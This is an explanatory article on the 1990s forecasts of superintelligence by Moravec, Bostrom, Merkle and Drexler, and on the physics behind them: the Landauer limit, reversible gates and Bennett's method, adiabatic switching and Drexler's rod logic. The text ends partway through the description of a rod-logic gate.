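# Molecular, reversible and nanoscale computing in the superintelligence forecasts of the 1990s

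## What the forecasters expected of computers in the 1990s

Between 1986 and about 2000, a small group of writers forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence within decades. Several of them also expected a new kind of computer with nanoscale parts, the size of molecules. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, or a few atoms across. A computer with parts on that scale might do the work of a brain in a speck of matter while using very little power. Some of the designs were also reversible, meaning they avoided erasing information and so gave off less heat. None of these machines is in general use today, but ordinary silicon chips, many thousands working together, have reached the speeds that the forecasters assigned to the brain.

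### The forecasters and their circle

The machines in these forecasts came mostly from the work of K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) was the first book-length account of molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build machines to atomic specification, and his *Nanosystems* (1992) gave the technical analysis. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, studied how little energy a computation needs. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared computers with brains and projected when computers would catch up. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, turned such projections into an argument about superintelligence. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and popular author, collected growth curves from many technologies and found the same exponential shape in them.

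Many of them argued with one another on the extropian mailing list, an e-mail forum of the Extropy Institute. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the institute in 1992 to promote the use of technology to surpass human limits, as Bostrom recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). The list may be slightly older, since More dated its beginning to "1991 or 1992". *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a recent introduction to the archive, lists Drexler, Bostrom, Kurzweil, the economist Robin Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney among the notable members. In September 1998 members spent two weeks discussing the "singularity", the idea that machine intelligence will bring a sudden break in human history. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the term, joined in, and Hanson later compiled *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*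 (1998).

The forecasters were a small circle who read one another's work, so when two of them agree on a number, it often shows only that one had read the other. Merkle thanked Drexler and Moravec for comments on his 1989 article about the brain. Bostrom announced Moravec's best-known paper on the subject to the list when it appeared in March 1998, and he took his own lower figure for the brain from Moravec.

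### The speed of a computer and the speed of a brain

Every forecast compared the speed of computers with the speed that the forecaster assumed for a brain. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, put the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10^12 ops (operations per second) and the brain at between 10^14 and 10^17 ops. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the largest machines at a few million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and the brain at 100 million MIPS. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, estimated the brain's speed at 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

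| Forecast | Fastest computer | Brain | What counts as an operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^12, expected in 1991 | 10^13 to 10^16 | Floating-point operations for the computer; synapse operations or analogue additions for the brain |
| Moravec, 1998 | a few times 10^12 | 10^14 | Instructions |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 10^14 to 10^17 | "Ops", left undefined |

The units in the last column differ, so a factor of ten between two figures means little. An instruction may add two numbers or only fetch one from memory, a floating-point operation does arithmetic on numbers with many digits, and a synapse operation passes one nerve signal between cells. The forecasters knew this but compared the figures anyway, because they thought a gap of several powers of ten would remain even if the units were only roughly equivalent.

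Bostrom's gap is a factor of about 67 for the low estimate of the brain's computing power and about 67,000 for the high one, or roughly six and sixteen doublings. If computers double in speed every 12 to 18 months, six doublings take six to nine years and sixteen take 16 to 24. Bostrom's dates, 2004 to 2008 for the low estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the high one, are close to the results of this calculation.

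Those dates are for the world's best machines, which AI researchers could not expect to use. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get the same capacity. Moravec thought nobody would devote a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars to imitating one human being, so he asked when computing power equal to a brain's would cost about $1,000. He predicted that home computers would have it before 2030.

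### Moore's law and the expected limit of silicon

These forecasts relied on Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Others soon attached his name to looser statements about speed or price. In his main text, Bostrom wrote that processor speed doubled every 18 months, and he added that the latest data suggested 12. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months multiplies speed by about a thousand, every 18 months by about a hundred, and every two years by only 32. Gregory Sullivan called the law one of the more successful rules of thumb in *PREDICTION* (1996), a post to the extropian list, but he warned against naive extrapolation. He also noted that people were misquoting the original doubling time.

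Bostrom preferred to restate Moore's law as exponential growth in the computing power that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum of money will buy. The restated law does not depend on any particular device, so it would still hold if transistors stopped shrinking but manufacturers found another way to keep doubling the computing power they sell for the same price.

Progress up to then had come from shrinking components. A smaller component switches faster, uses less energy and leaves room for more components beside it, and for decades chip makers had got all of these gains at once by making finer patterns on silicon. Many people in the 1990s expected this to end soon. *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter of the popular book *Unbounding the Future* (1991) by Drexler and his co-authors, quoted John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, who thought existing electronics might be less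 than ten years from "hitting the wall". Bostrom expected the industry to reach the physical limit of the silicon technology of his day in about 2007, though he offered no calculation for the year. Moravec described a wave of articles in 1996 that gave more specific reasons for concern. New chip plants cost about a billion dollars each. Features were approaching 0.1 micrometres, the wavelength of the ultraviolet light that printed them. Electrons would soon leak out of such small transistors by quantum tunnelling, the wires were crowding out the components, and the chips were getting hotter.

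Walker saw the limits of conventional chips as a reason to invest in molecular electronics, which he thought could yield devices a thousand times faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient than those in use. Moravec instead recalled that experienced engineers had warned of much the same limits in the mid-1970s, when chips held about ten thousand components and features were nearing 3 micrometres. They had written that chips would produce too much heat and that the wavelength of light was too long to make smaller features. The industry then switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered the voltages and improved the heat sinks, often with methods that had been in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up.

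Bostrom was more guarded than Moravec about the limits of miniaturization. A transistor cannot be smaller than an atom, so one false alarm about the limit does not show that the next will also be false. Bostrom listed several ways around the limit already under development, including extreme ultraviolet light, stacked layers of circuitry and many processors working in parallel. But he gave Moore's law little predictive power beyond about 2012. After that, he wrote, a forecaster would have to look directly at what physics allows and accept wider error bars on the dates. In discussing hardware, he mentioned molecular nanotechnology only in a note, as something to consider "in the longer term".

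### Energy per operation and the problem of heat

Of the worries about silicon, heat is the one that carries over to any successor, because every kind of computer turns some energy into heat when it operates. Michael Frank, an American computer engineer who specialises in reversible computing, gives the basic relation in *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005):

R = F × P

Here R is the number of useful operations per second, F is the number of operations per joule dissipated, and P is the power in watts. If P cannot rise, because the battery is small or the chip would melt, the only way to compute faster is to use less energy per operation.

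Merkle had applied the same reasoning to the brain. He estimated that a nerve impulse uses at least 5 × 10^-15 joules for each millimetre it travels, and he assumed that about 10 watts were available for such signalling. That much power allows at most 2 × 10^15 one-millimetre steps per second.

In the same article Merkle expected a mature nanotechnology to deliver a desktop computer capable of 10^25 gate operations per second. (A gate operation is an elementary step of logic, and one instruction takes a great many of them.) If each gate operation used as much energy as a nerve impulse uses to travel one millimetre, the computer would need 50 gigawatts, the output of about fifty large power stations. In a post to the newsgroup sci.nanotech in June 1989, Merkle estimated that Drexler's rod logic, a proposed mechanical logic of sliding molecular rods, would dissipate about 10^-21 joules for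 the equivalent of a gate operation. At that rate the computer would need 10 kilowatts, about what four kitchen ovens draw. That is still a lot of heat for a desktop machine, but it is five million times less than the first figure, which explains why the forecasters cared so much about energy per operation.

Heat is a second difficulty that comes with small size. The heat a block of machinery produces grows with its volume, but the heat it can shed grows with its surface area. Suppose a cube of edge L has a power density of p watts per unit of volume, and its six faces can shed at most q watts per unit of area. The cube stays cool only if pL³ ≤ 6qL², so its edge can be no longer than 6q/p.

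Robert Freitas, in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), gave the power density of Drexler's mechanical computers as about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, or a megawatt per cubic centimetre, when they run at around a billion cycles per second. Frank's 1997 lecture slide *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies* gives cooling rates of 100 watts per square centimetre for passive cooling and 10 kilowatts per square centimetre for a system of branching coolant pipes that Drexler had proposed. At these rates, a solid cube of the computers can measure at most 6 micrometres along an edge with passive cooling, which is smaller than most human cells, and 0.6 millimetres with Drexler's pipes. A larger machine has to run more slowly, leave gaps between its parts, or give off less heat per operation.

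These cubes would still be very fast computers if they worked as specified. Freitas's figures imply about 10^28 instructions per second per cubic metre. At that density, the 6-micrometre cube would run at about 2 × 10^12 instructions per second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 1997. The 0.6-millimetre cube would exceed Bostrom's highest figure for the brain about twenty times over, while using roughly 200 watts. These calculations describe machines that nobody had built, and they take only heat into account.

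Electronic chips face the same constraint. Merkle (1993), in *Reversible electronic logic using switches*, argued that heat would limit how densely designers could pack gates unless the energy of each logic operation fell dramatically. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a minimum now called the Landauer limit, which Merkle expected to become significant within one to two decades. Any design that dissipates less than this per operation, as rod logic was supposed to, must perform most of its operations without erasing bits.

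### Possibility, dates and superintelligence

Writers on molecular, reversible and nanoscale computers often conflated three claims that each need a different kind of evidence: that physics permits such computers, that somebody would build them by a certain date, and that they would bring superintelligence.

Calculations like those above bear on whether the machines are physically possible. A designer uses known physical laws to work out how the parts would move and how much heat they would give off, and checks that nothing breaks. Even a sound calculation is very little help in predicting when the machines will be built. Bostrom made this point in 1998, writing that we can learn from a feasibility study at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and not when. His 2005 history applied the same reasoning to Drexler's wider programme. Even if molecular nanotechnology is physically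 possible, he thought it very difficult to determine in advance how hard it will be to develop and how long that will take.

Drexler was less careful about the distinction, at least when writing for the public. In a forecast dated 1993, now in Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet, he wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to devices of molecular size "around 2015", when a million supercomputers of the day could fit in a pocket. He then assured readers that detailed studies already showed how such devices could work and how to make them. Those studies support only the possibility of such devices, but a reader could easily take them as support for the date too, which comes from extending a trend line. Dated forecasts were common in his circle. In 1995 Drexler and six other extropians estimated when indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat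 asteroids would arrive, according to *A double feature on the Extropians*.

The claim about superintelligence depends less on the other two than it seems to. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and he did not specify what it would run on. Moravec thought that molecular computers would eventually be important, but that humanlike robots would probably arrive without them. On that view, the forecast of machine intelligence would still hold even if Drexler's machines failed completely.

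The forecasts also depended on advances in software. Merkle predicted that one desktop machine would match a billion to a trillion people if it had the right software, which nobody had written. Bostrom based his timetable for software on "a wild guess" that neuroscience would need about fifteen years to work out the brain's basic principles. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half.

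Hanson raised the same weakness in a comment on Moravec's paper in March 1998. Moravec had shown that programs for chess, vision and speech improved as their computers got faster. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on processor speed. They had chosen problems that they thought were limited by knowledge, and if they were right, faster machines alone would not produce progress on them. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a giant mistake in trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious rest requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He was conceding much of Hanson's point, since a faster computer does not come with that knowledge.

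## Reversible computing: how to compute without erasing

To stay below the Landauer limit, a computer has to avoid most erasures. This looks difficult because ordinary programs constantly overwrite their memory and ordinary circuits discard information at almost every gate. Rolf Landauer, the IBM physicist who identified the limit in 1961, believed that useful computers could not avoid such steps. His colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that they could, though they would need more time or memory. The most energy-efficient designs of the following decades relied on Bennett's result.

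### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

The laws of mechanics are reversible, so the exact state of an isolated system fixes its past as well as its future, and two different states never merge into one. Erasing a bit sets a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, so the difference between the two cases must persist outside the cell. Frank and Knight (1997), in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, explain that it moves into the random motion of the surrounding atoms, where nobody can recover it.

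Their derivation of the limit has three steps:

1. Suppose the surroundings could be in any of N microscopic states before the erasure. Afterwards there must be at least 2N possible states, N for each value the bit might have had.
2. The entropy of the surroundings is the natural logarithm of the number of states, S = ln N. Doubling the number adds ln 2, or about 0.693.
3. Temperature is by definition the energy it takes to add one unit of entropy. In ordinary units that energy is kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so adding ln 2 takes kT ln 2.

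Boltzmann's constant is 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, kT is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules, and multiplying by 0.693 gives 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, or 2.9 zeptojoules (zJ).

According to Frank and Knight, the most efficient commercial circuits in 1997 stored each bit as about 1.5 × 10^-14 joules of electrical energy, all of which became heat whenever the bit changed. That is about five million times the Landauer limit.

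### Gates that lose information and gates that do not

An AND gate has two inputs and one output, and the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

| A | B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an AND gate outputs 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it. When all four possible pairs are equally likely, the inputs carry 2 bits of information and the output carries only 0.811. The gate loses the other 1.189 bits, the same figure that *Conservative Logic* (Fredkin and Toffoli, 1982) gives for the closely related NAND gate. At room temperature, this loss releases at least 3.4 zJ of heat per operation.

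Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, both at MIT, studied gates that lose nothing. The Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs. A control bit C passes through unchanged. If C is 0, the other two bits also pass straight through, and if C is 1, they swap places. (Fredkin and Toffoli's own version swaps when C is 0, which makes no difference to the argument.)

| Input (CAB) | Output (CAB) |
|---|---|
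| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 110 |
| 110 | 101 |
| 111 | 111 |

Each of the eight combinations appears exactly once on the right, so the output always determines the input. Fixing B at 0 makes the gate act as an AND gate, because the third output is then 1 only when C and A are both 1. The other two outputs are unwanted "garbage bits" that preserve the information an AND gate would lose. The similar Toffoli gate passes two bits unchanged and flips a third if both of them are 1. Suitable arrangements of either gate can perform any logical function.

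A Fredkin gate also never changes the number of 1s, so a physical object can stand for each 1 and the gate only has to steer it. Fredkin and Toffoli imagined a computer that performs logic through collisions between frictionless billiard balls. Bennett and Landauer (1985), in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*, pointed out that its main flaw is that the thermal motion of the molecules in the balls would knock them off course after a few dozen collisions. A mechanism to correct their paths would have to discard information about how they had strayed, which dissipates energy.

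Bennett and Landauer also described a sturdier machine, in which a single mechanism pushes balls through pipes filled with a viscous fluid. The friction is proportional to speed, so moving the balls half as fast over the same distance loses half the energy. The loss has no minimum if the machine can run as slowly as needed. The practical designs for reversible computers all save energy by running more slowly in this way.

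### Compute, copy, run backwards

Garbage bits pile up as reversible gates run, and erasing them would release all the heat that the gates had avoided. Bennett's 1973 method removes them without erasing anything. The computer calculates the answer, keeping every intermediate result, and copies the answer into a blank part of its memory. Then it runs the calculation in reverse, so that each gate turns its outputs back into its inputs and the garbage disappears step by step. At the end, the memory holds only the original input and the answer.

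The unavoidable energy use comes from clearing the old answer to make room for a new one. Clearing a 32-bit answer takes at least 32 times 2.9 zJ, however many billions of steps led to it. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* credits the physicist Richard Feynman with observing that the minimum energy depends on the length of the answer, not the length of the calculation.

The circuit form of Bennett's method is the retractile cascade. Its gates are arranged in rows, and each row takes its inputs from the one before. A clock activates the rows one after another, and every row holds its outputs steady because later rows depend on them. Once the last row has settled, the circuit copies the result into an output register, and the clock then deactivates the rows from last to first. J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, published retractile designs for an adder and other standard components in 1994.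 According to *Nanomedicine*, a conventional computer erases between 0.1 and 1 bit per gate in each cycle, while a retractile one might average less than 10^-4. Drexler's rod logic also uses a retractile cascade.

This method reduces heat but takes more time. A cascade of 20 rows needs 20 clock steps to reach its answer and 20 more to retract, and no row can start on a new problem until all 40 are finished. An ordinary processor can take in new data at every step. In 1994, Saed Younis and Thomas Knight at MIT devised a style of reversible circuit that can do this too.

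For long programs, memory is a bigger problem than time. Bennett's 1973 method only about doubles the running time, but the computer must store data for every step. A program that runs for one minute at 100 million instructions per second takes six billion steps. If each step saves one 32-bit number, the stored history fills 24 gigabytes, far more than a desktop computer of the 1990s could hold.

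In 1989 Bennett published a second method that needs much less memory. The computer runs the first half of the calculation and saves the midpoint. It runs the second half from there and saves the result, then runs the first half backwards to clear the midpoint. This takes three half-length runs where an ordinary computer needs two. The computer treats each half the same way, and each quarter within it, so every doubling of the calculation's length triples the running time. A calculation that takes t steps on an ordinary computer therefore takes about t^1.58 steps, because 2^1.58 is roughly 3. Frank and Knight worked out that the one-minute program would take about a year.

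Other methods do no better overall. In 1997, a group led by Klaus-Jörn Lange found a method that uses no extra memory, but its running time can grow exponentially. Frank and a colleague proved that no fully general method can keep both time and memory within a constant factor of the original program's.

These penalties apply to programs written for ordinary computers. Some problems are naturally suited to a reversible machine, especially the simulation of physical systems that are reversible. Frank and Knight used a simulated reversible processor to test a program that follows the quantum wave of an electron. The program ran at a constant speed without accumulating garbage data. Simulating a brain would probably be harder, because a nerve cell that either fires or stays silent in response to thousands of inputs discards most of the information in them, much as an AND gate does.

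### Adiabatic switching

Hall's two rules for efficient nanocomputers were to erase as few bits as possible and to eliminate the energy losses in operations that erase nothing. Retractile cascades reduce the number of bits erased. In electronic circuits, adiabatic switching reduces the energy lost in the other operations.

A wire in a chip holds a 1 when it carries a voltage V and a 0 when it carries none. It stores charge like a capacitor of capacitance C, and the transistor that connects it to the power supply has a resistance R. If the transistor suddenly connects an uncharged wire to the full voltage, the supply delivers a charge CV at voltage V, which takes CV² of energy. Half of this energy is stored on the wire, and the other half, CV²/2, turns into heat in the transistor, whatever the value of R. When the circuit later drains the wire to ground, the stored half becomes heat too.

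Adiabatic switching raises the supply voltage gradually over a time t, so that the charge arrives as a small, steady current of CV/t. A current I heats a resistance at a rate of I²R, which gives

loss = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

The formula holds when t is much longer than RC, the time the wire naturally takes to charge. Frank (2012) writes the same loss as Q²R/t, where Q is the charge CV. When the supply voltage falls, the energy flows back out of the wire, and a resonant power supply can store it for the next cycle.

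Frank and Knight assumed that the best silicon process available in 1997 had a resistance of 10,000 ohms, a capacitance of 60 femtofarads (6 × 10^-14 farads) and a supply voltage of 1 volt. RC is then 0.6 nanoseconds, and CV² is 6 × 10^-14 joules.

| Switching time | Heat per switch, in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 3 × 10^-14 | 10 million |
| 6 nanoseconds | 6 × 10^-15 | 2 million |
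| 1 microsecond | 3.6 × 10^-17 | 12,500 |
| 12.5 milliseconds | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |

Taking a microsecond for each switch cuts the energy loss by a factor of more than 800. Reaching the Landauer limit would mean switching only 80 times a second, and that figure does not include the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off. Slowing down ordinary silicon can save a lot of energy, but matching the forecasters' figures at useful speeds required components with much lower resistance or capacitance.

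Adiabatic switching also depends on reversible logic. A transistor must never turn on while there is a voltage across it, because the charge would rush through and lose its energy as heat. The supply therefore has to start its ramp at the wire's existing voltage. If the wire might hold 0 or 1 and no other signal indicates which, the circuit cannot apply the right ramp reliably. Reversible logic keeps such a signal available. Frank adds that a transistor must not turn off while a significant current flows through it, unless the current has another path. Several early families of "adiabatic" circuits broke this rule without their designers noticing, so they were never fully adiabatic.

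### The paper designs and the cost of cooling

The parametric quantron was the oldest design the nanotechnology writers discussed. Konstantin Likharev, a physicist specialising in superconducting electronics, described it in 1982. It was to use Josephson junctions, thin barriers between superconductors through which a current can pass without resistance. Merkle publicised it on sci.nanotech in 1989 because he thought few people in nanotechnology had heard of it. He reported a loss of 10^-24 joules per operation at 4 kelvin, with each operation taking a nanosecond.

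Merkle's reversible logic of 1993 used electronic switches, and he also worked on a version that moves packets of charge. In his patent on that version, which he filed for Xerox in November 1992, the packets keep their separate identities throughout the logic operations and never merge. Frank and Knight took from his 1993 analysis a figure of about 3 × 10^-21 joules for the energy lost in moving 100 electrons through a transistor of the smallest possible size, at a rate of a billion moves a second. That is roughly the Landauer limit, and the loss would be smaller at lower speeds.

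Merkle and Drexler's helical logic, published in 1996, had the lowest estimated energy loss. Single electrons would travel along helical tracks, carried forward by a rotating electric field like water in an Archimedean screw. At a logic gate, one track splits in two, and the branch an electron takes depends on whether an electron on a neighbouring track repels it. The process also works in reverse, so two tracks can merge without losing information. Merkle and Drexler calculated a loss of about 10^-27 joules per operation at 1 kelvin and ten billion operations per second.

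*Nanomedicine* gives the loss in helical logic as about 10^-7 kT, which is right only if T is room temperature. At 1 kelvin, kT is 300 times smaller, so the loss is nearly 10^-4 of the thermal energy around the device. The comparison with room temperature also leaves out the energy needed to move heat from the cold computer to the warmer room. An ideal refrigerator that removes heat Q at temperature T releases Q × 300/T into a room at 300 kelvin, and real refrigerators need several times more energy.

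| Design | Loss per operation, in joules | Operating temperature | Heat released at 300 K with an ideal refrigerator, in joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle's charge transfer | 3 × 10^-21 | 300 K | 3 × 10^-21 |
| Parametric quantron | 10^-24 | 4 K | 7.5 × 10^-23 |
| Helical logic | 10^-27 | 1 K | 3 × 10^-25 |

Even counting the energy used for refrigeration, the parametric quantron and helical logic stay well below the Landauer limit for a machine at room temperature, which is possible only because they erase nothing. Cooling a computer does not reduce the total energy needed for erasure, as Frank and Knight explain, because the heat still ends up in the surroundings. A computer that discharges its heat into the atmosphere must dissipate at least 2.9 zJ for every bit it erases, however cold its circuits are. A machine in space that could radiate directly to the 3-kelvin background would need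 to dissipate only a hundredth of that.

Merkle warned in 1989 that his figures for the parametric quantron and rod logic were not directly comparable. By those figures, the quantron lost a thousand times less energy, but it ran 20 times more slowly and at 4 kelvin. If rod logic's loss falls in proportion to its speed, slowing it to one operation per nanosecond would reduce the loss from 10^-21 to 5 × 10^-23 joules. Including the energy for an ideal refrigerator, the quantron uses 7.5 × 10^-23 joules, so its advantage disappears. All these figures are calculations, and they can include only the sources of loss that the designers had thought of.

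### Why a large machine might run faster if it is reversible

Frank and Knight argued that reversibility would make a large enough computer faster as well as more economical. In an irreversible computer of width d, every operation produces at least a fixed amount of heat, which can leave only through the surface. The number of operations per second therefore cannot grow faster than the surface area, which is proportional to d², so beyond a certain thickness, extra layers of circuitry add no speed.

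In a reversible computer, the heat from each operation falls as the devices slow down. If each device performs f operations per second, the heat per operation is proportional to f, and the heat per second to f². The machine contains a number of devices proportional to d³, so it produces heat in proportion to d³f². Its surface can shed heat in proportion to d². Setting these equal gives

f ∝ 1/√d

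total operations per second ∝ d³ × f ∝ d^(5/2)

If both machines become 100 times wider, the irreversible one becomes 10,000 times faster and the reversible one 100,000 times faster. Each device in the reversible machine runs at a tenth of its previous speed, but the machine has a million times as many devices.

The size at which a reversible machine becomes the better choice depends on the technology. Frank and Knight estimated that one made in the silicon technology of 1997 would need about 200 layers of circuits, a stack 0.2 millimetres thick, to beat that year's ordinary chips with ordinary cooling. They also compared it with an ideal irreversible machine that gives off only the Landauer limit of heat for each erased bit. To beat that, the silicon machine would have to be as large as the inner solar system, but a machine built from rod logic would need to be only 2.8 micrometres thick.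 Both comparisons with the ideal machine assume a hypothetical coolant that carries away about 290 kilowatts per square centimetre at room temperature, almost 30 times as much as Drexler's branching pipes.

The advantage also depends on the task. If a job splits into independent pieces, as some large searches do, the processors can be placed far apart and heat is no obstacle. Reversibility helps when neighbouring processors must exchange data constantly, as in a weather simulation. Frank and Knight analysed simulations of a cube with N elements along each edge. If the computer's width can grow only in proportion to N, the reversible machine gains a factor of about √N, or 32 for a thousand elements, ignoring constant factors. If the processors can spread out without limit, the guaranteed gain is only N^(1/12), which is less than a factor of two for the same cube. Frank and Knight did not know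 whether there was any gain for computations other than simulations of reversible systems.

### Measuring the heat of a single bit

For about fifty years after Landauer's paper, nobody could measure such small amounts of heat. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the first successful test, which came in 2012. A laser trap held a microscopic particle in one of two positions, which stood for 0 and 1. The experimenters erased the bit by reshaping the trap so that the particle ended up in one chosen position wherever it had started, and they calculated the heat from its recorded movements. As they slowed the erasure, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

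Other groups repeated the test with different kinds of memory. One stored the bit in the direction of a tiny magnet's magnetisation, and *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) describes the result as compatible with the limit. The latest such experiment, reported by Barros, Whitelam and colleagues in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026), stored the bit in the position of a vibrating microscopic beam. The energy used in erasures lasting about 0.2 seconds matched the limit, with an uncertainty of 1 percent. For slow erasures, the energy used above the limit was inversely proportional to the time taken. At 39 milliseconds, this extra energy comes to about 0.1 kT, or 14 percent of the limit. When the erasure was too quick for heat to escape, the beam warmed up and the energy needed rose further,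 although a method designed by a neural network needed only a quarter of the energy of the simple one.

A memory for a working computer would have to erase much faster than this. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026) describes one candidate, in which the bit is the position of a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting film. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, the physicists estimated that erasing a bit dissipates about five times the Landauer limit, at 4.2 kelvin and 150,000 operations per second. They based the estimate on simulations and on the energy lost as an alternating current rocked the vortex back and forth, without measuring an erasure. One of the three referees opposed publication, arguing that the experiment had not measured work at all. The most efficient positions also hold a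 bit for less than a millisecond before the vortex hops by itself. Operating at 4.2 kelvin lowers the Landauer limit, but even ideal refrigeration would use enough energy to cancel the saving, so the total energy is still at least five times the room-temperature limit.

Some experiments have seemed to beat the limit. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews one in which erasing a bit took less than kT ln 2 of energy on average. The memory stored the bit as a particle in one of two resting places of different sizes. Moving the particle into the larger one gives it more possible positions, and this gain in entropy offsets part of the loss from the erasure. The simple formula assumes two equal states, so the result doesn't contradict the physics behind it.

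*Computing study refutes famous claim that 'information is physical'* (2016), an article on Phys.org, reported that an experiment with an OR gate had settled the controversy by showing that a logically irreversible gate doesn't have to dissipate a minimum amount of energy. An OR gate loses information if one looks only at its output. But if the inputs still exist somewhere in the apparatus, the whole system has lost nothing, and under Landauer's argument it doesn't have to dissipate energy until someone erases them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the limit on erasure.

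### The dispute over the proof

Experiments can show that particular memories reach the limit, but the claim that every possible memory must obey it rests on the theoretical argument. John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, attacked that argument in *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005). The usual proofs treat a cell with an unknown value as if it could move between 0 and 1, which gives it an extra ln 2 of entropy that must go elsewhere when the cell is erased. Norton objected that the cell holds one value or the other before erasure, and that our not knowing which does not change its physical state.

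The standard reply focuses on the erasing mechanism rather than the individual cell. A useful mechanism has to work without information about the bit's value, so the same physical process must take both a 0 and a 1 to the same final state. Since reversible laws never merge two states, the difference has to end up in the surroundings, whichever value the cell held on a given occasion. A mechanism could instead read the bit first and treat the two cases differently, but it would then hold a record of the value, and clearing that record would be another erasure. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) defends this view, arguing that the limit follows rigorously from statistical physics. The reply is convincing if one accepts that entropy should be calculated by averaging over many uses of the mechanism, which Norton rejects.

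If Norton's 2005 objection were correct, the low-energy designs would still be possible, but there would be less reason to make them reversible. His later papers raised a problem with the designs themselves. Thermal motion pushes molecule-sized parts backwards as well as forwards, so he argued that each step needs a driving force that dissipates several kT to be reliable, whether or not the step erases anything. Bennett and Landauer had described machines that avoid dissipating this much energy at every step. One links all the moving parts so that they advance together, and another lets thermal motion carry the computation back and forth under a very weak forward push, which makes it slow.

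Some experimental evidence also supports the case for reversible computing. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* cites a test in which experimenters moved charge through a resistor without erasing information and lost far less energy there than kT ln 2. The measurement covered the resistor but not the equipment that drove the charge, and a complete computer would have to recover the energy in that equipment as well.

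## Rod logic: a computer made of sliding molecular rods

Rod logic computes with moving parts instead of electric charge. A rod about a nanometre wide slides a short distance to represent one value of a bit and stays put to represent the other. Drexler worked the idea out from a single gate to a complete processor, with its own power supply and cooling system. He published it in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), supervised by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and again in *Nanosystems* (1992). *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes it as perhaps the best-characterised mechanical nanocomputer, though nobody has built one.

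Mechanical logic is older than electronics. In the 1840s Thomas Fowler built a calculating device from sliding wooden rods, each with three possible positions. In 1954 Minsky and a colleague built a computer whose logic elements ran on water pressure, at about 30 cycles per second. Mechanical parts become far faster when shrunk to molecules, but they remain slower than electronic parts of the same size could be, because atomic nuclei are much heavier than electrons. *Nanomedicine* puts the limit for mechanical switches at about 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and suggests that electronic ones might be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Rods are easier to analyse, however. An engineer can estimate how far a rod of known stiffness will bend or stretch, while in 1990 it was much harder to predict how electrons would behave in a circuit a few atoms wide. Drexler wanted to show what physics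 permits, so being able to calculate how a design would behave mattered more to him than its speed.

### One gate, step by step

An interlock is the crossing of two rods at right angles inside a solid housing. Each rod carries a knob near the crossing. If the input rod's knob is in the path of the output rod's knob, the output rod cannot slide until the input rod moves its knob out of the way. An interlock occupies about 16 cubic nanometres.

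A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1, and designers can build any logical function from NAND gates alone. In rod logic, one way to make a NAND gate is to run two input rods across one output rod. Each input rod slides to represent a 1, and its knob blocks the output rod until the input rod slides.

| Input rod A | Input rod B | Output rod | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays (0) | Stays (0) | Cannot move | 1 |
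| Stays (0) | Slides (1) | Cannot move | 1 |
| Slides (1) | Stays (0) | Cannot move | 1 |
| Slides (1) | Slides (1) | Slides | 0 |

An output rod that stays put represents 1, the opposite of the convention for the input rods. The designer can account for this by placing the knobs at the next crossing to block in whichever position is needed.

A clock, which consists of rods moving steadily back and forth, drives the gate through springs:

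1. The clock pulls on the input rods, and each one slides or stays according to the logic before it.
2. While the input rods hold their positions, the clock pulls on the output rod. If both knobs are out of the way, the rod slides until it hits a stop. If either knob blocks it, the rod stays still and its spring stretches.
3. The output rod holds its position while the next gates use it as an input.
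4. The clock eases off the output rod, which returns to its starting place. A stretched spring gives its energy back to the clock.
5. Only then do the input rods return.

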